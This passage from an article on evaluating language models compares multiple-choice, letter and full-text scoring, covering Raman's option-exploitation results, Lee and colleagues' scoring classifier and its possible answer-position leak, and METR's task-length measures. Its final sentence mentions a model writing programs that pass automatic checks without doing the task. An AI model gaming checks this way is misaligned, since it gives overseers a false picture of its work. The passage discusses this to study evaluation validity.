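where $A_{MC}$ is accuracy with *k* options and $A_{FT}$ is accuracy with written answers. The part in brackets is the score the model would get if it chose correctly whenever it could write the answer and guessed the rest of the time. OpenAI's o3 wrote correct answers to 77% of the questions, so with four options it should score about 83%. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with the options in view. Reasoning models generally had higher values of *E* than other models, although the strongest ones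 had less room to improve.

A model may calculate a slightly wrong answer and pick the nearest option. This accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. A model can also substitute each option into an equation to see which one works, which requires some mathematics but is easier than solving the equation. Raman and colleagues call any such gain "exploitation", which is a harsh term for checking work against the options.

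The options had less influence when the models saw them only after reasoning. Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice remains a good guide to written performance when the options are withheld in this way. This is hard to do with reasoning models, because many reason again when the options appear. Users can switch off reasoning in Qwen3 models, so the researchers could make them choose at once. The Qwen3 models had gained more from reasoning with the question and options together than any model without built-in reasoning did.

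The size of the gap also depends on grading. Raman and colleagues used fixed rules to compare numbers and formulas, and marked a number wrong if it had too many digits and the extra ones were inaccurate. They left out questions whose official answers the rules could not handle, but a correct answer in an unexpected form could still count as wrong. Such errors lower only the written scores, so they make the options look more helpful than they are. Grading with a model that accepts different wordings would probably have produced a smaller gap.

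Harder wrong options did not reliably solve the problem. With the questions hidden, most models gained less from MMLU-Pro's options than from MMLU's, after adjusting for the number of options. But two Mistral models gained more from MMLU-Pro's, and reasoning models gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than other models did.

### Letters and full text

A model can also answer without seeing a list of options if the evaluator scores the text of each option separately. Early work on T0 did not compare this method directly with letter scoring, but it showed that listing the options could help. For *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting*, Orlanski (2022) adapted 95 prompts from many tasks, tested them with the 3-billion-parameter T0 on eight datasets, and ranked them from best to worst. Prompts that listed the options had a median rank of 33, compared with 52 for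 those that did not. When the options were clearly separated, as in "A) yes B) no C) maybe", the median rank was 22.

On RTE, median accuracy was 73.3% with prompts written for MathQA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems, and 61.4% with RTE's own prompts, adapted in the same way. This fits other evidence that T0 could do better with a prompt from an unrelated task. But the prompts differed in wording and length as well as in how they presented the options, and a difference in rank does not show how many points of accuracy listing the options added.

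In the same year, Robinson and colleagues found that letter scoring was generally much more accurate than full-text scoring for OpenAI's Codex, which was good at connecting letters with options. With letter scoring, Codex set records on nine datasets. They concluded that earlier tests had underestimated large models.

More recent results show that the better method depends on the task. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral families without worked examples. They corrected full-text scores for the length of each option. The table gives average accuracy.

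| Benchmark | Letter scoring | Full-text scoring | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% | +36.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 69.4% | 39.7% | +29.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 73.5% | 43.9% | +29.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 89.1% | 62.6% | +26.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% | +23.5 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1% | 65.6% | −7.5 |
| PIQA | 60.3% | 78.0% | −17.8 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% | −36.4 |

Letter scoring was better for questions that require comparing the options, such as those beginning "Which of the following", while full-text scoring was better when the right option completes a passage or sentence. Lee and colleagues suggest that full-text scoring suits completion tasks because language models learn by predicting how texts continue. Giving the models up to ten worked examples narrowed the differences, but the weaker method often still did worse.

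Only letter scoring lets the model compare the options, but it also requires the model to connect its choice with a letter. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models did better on ARC because they could compare the options, or worse on HellaSwag because they struggled with the letters. Listing the options but scoring their text, as in T0's evaluation on RTE, would help separate these effects.

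Lee and colleagues also trained a small classifier to choose a scoring method for each question. One version learned from human rules, such as using full-text scoring when an option would complete the sentence. It usually lowered accuracy compared with the better single method, by an average of 17 points on OpenBookQA. The other version learned from which method had worked for the model on similar training questions. It raised accuracy by 5.7 points on HellaSwag, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 7.4 on PIQA, made little difference on most of the other benchmarks, and lowered accuracy on MMLU by 1.2 points.

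The gains may be inflated, because the paper lists the position of the correct answer among the classifier's inputs. Suppose a model scored by letter always chooses the first of two options. A classifier that knows the correct position can use letter scoring whenever the first option is right and full-text scoring otherwise. If full-text scoring is right 53% of the time, the combination is right about 76% of the time, although the model has learned nothing. On WinoGrande, which has two options, the smallest Qwen3 model rose from 52.9% with its better method to 81.2% with the classifier. The comparison between the two versions of the classifier is also in doubt, because only learning from the model's own successes, and not from human rules, would reward this trick. On SocialIQA, a benchmark left out of the classifier's training, the average gain was only 0.07 points.

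### What a format-dependent score measures

Lee and colleagues argue that using one format for every question underestimates what models can do. This is reasonable when a format prevents a model from giving an answer it could otherwise give. A question beginning "Which of the following" may make little sense without the list, so a low full-text score on it is weak evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) gives the example of a science question whose answer is "energy". A model chooses "fuel" from the list but writes that heat, light and sound are all forms of energy, so a grader who marked only the letter would miss the correct answer in its explanation.

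But the higher score is not always the more accurate one. Full-text scoring hides the list of options but still depends on how natural each option sounds. On HellaSwag, the 22 models averaged 70.8% with this method, slightly less than the 72.1% that the much smaller T5 reached without seeing the passages. A high score could therefore come partly from preferring the style of human writing rather than from common sense.

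Different formats also test different abilities. Recognising a correct answer is usually easier than producing one, and a model may do the first well but not the second, so the two scores support different claims. A multiple-choice score is relevant to a system that has to choose between given answers, but written answers are a better guide to most everyday use. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber estimate from a collection of ChatGPT conversations that at most about 7% of requests ask the model to evaluate or compare answers. Agreement between formats is better evidence of knowledge than a high score in one, as long as the model could not have memorised the answers.

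Some of the strongest recent evidence of ability comes from tasks that offer no options. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take skilled humans, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 it estimated this length at about an hour for the best models, and its estimates for newer models are longer. Most of METR's tasks involve software. A model cannot complete an hour's programming by preferring "yes" to "no" or spotting the odd one out in a list, so an option cue cannot explain these results. Other shortcuts might, such as writing a program that passes the automatic checks without doing the task.
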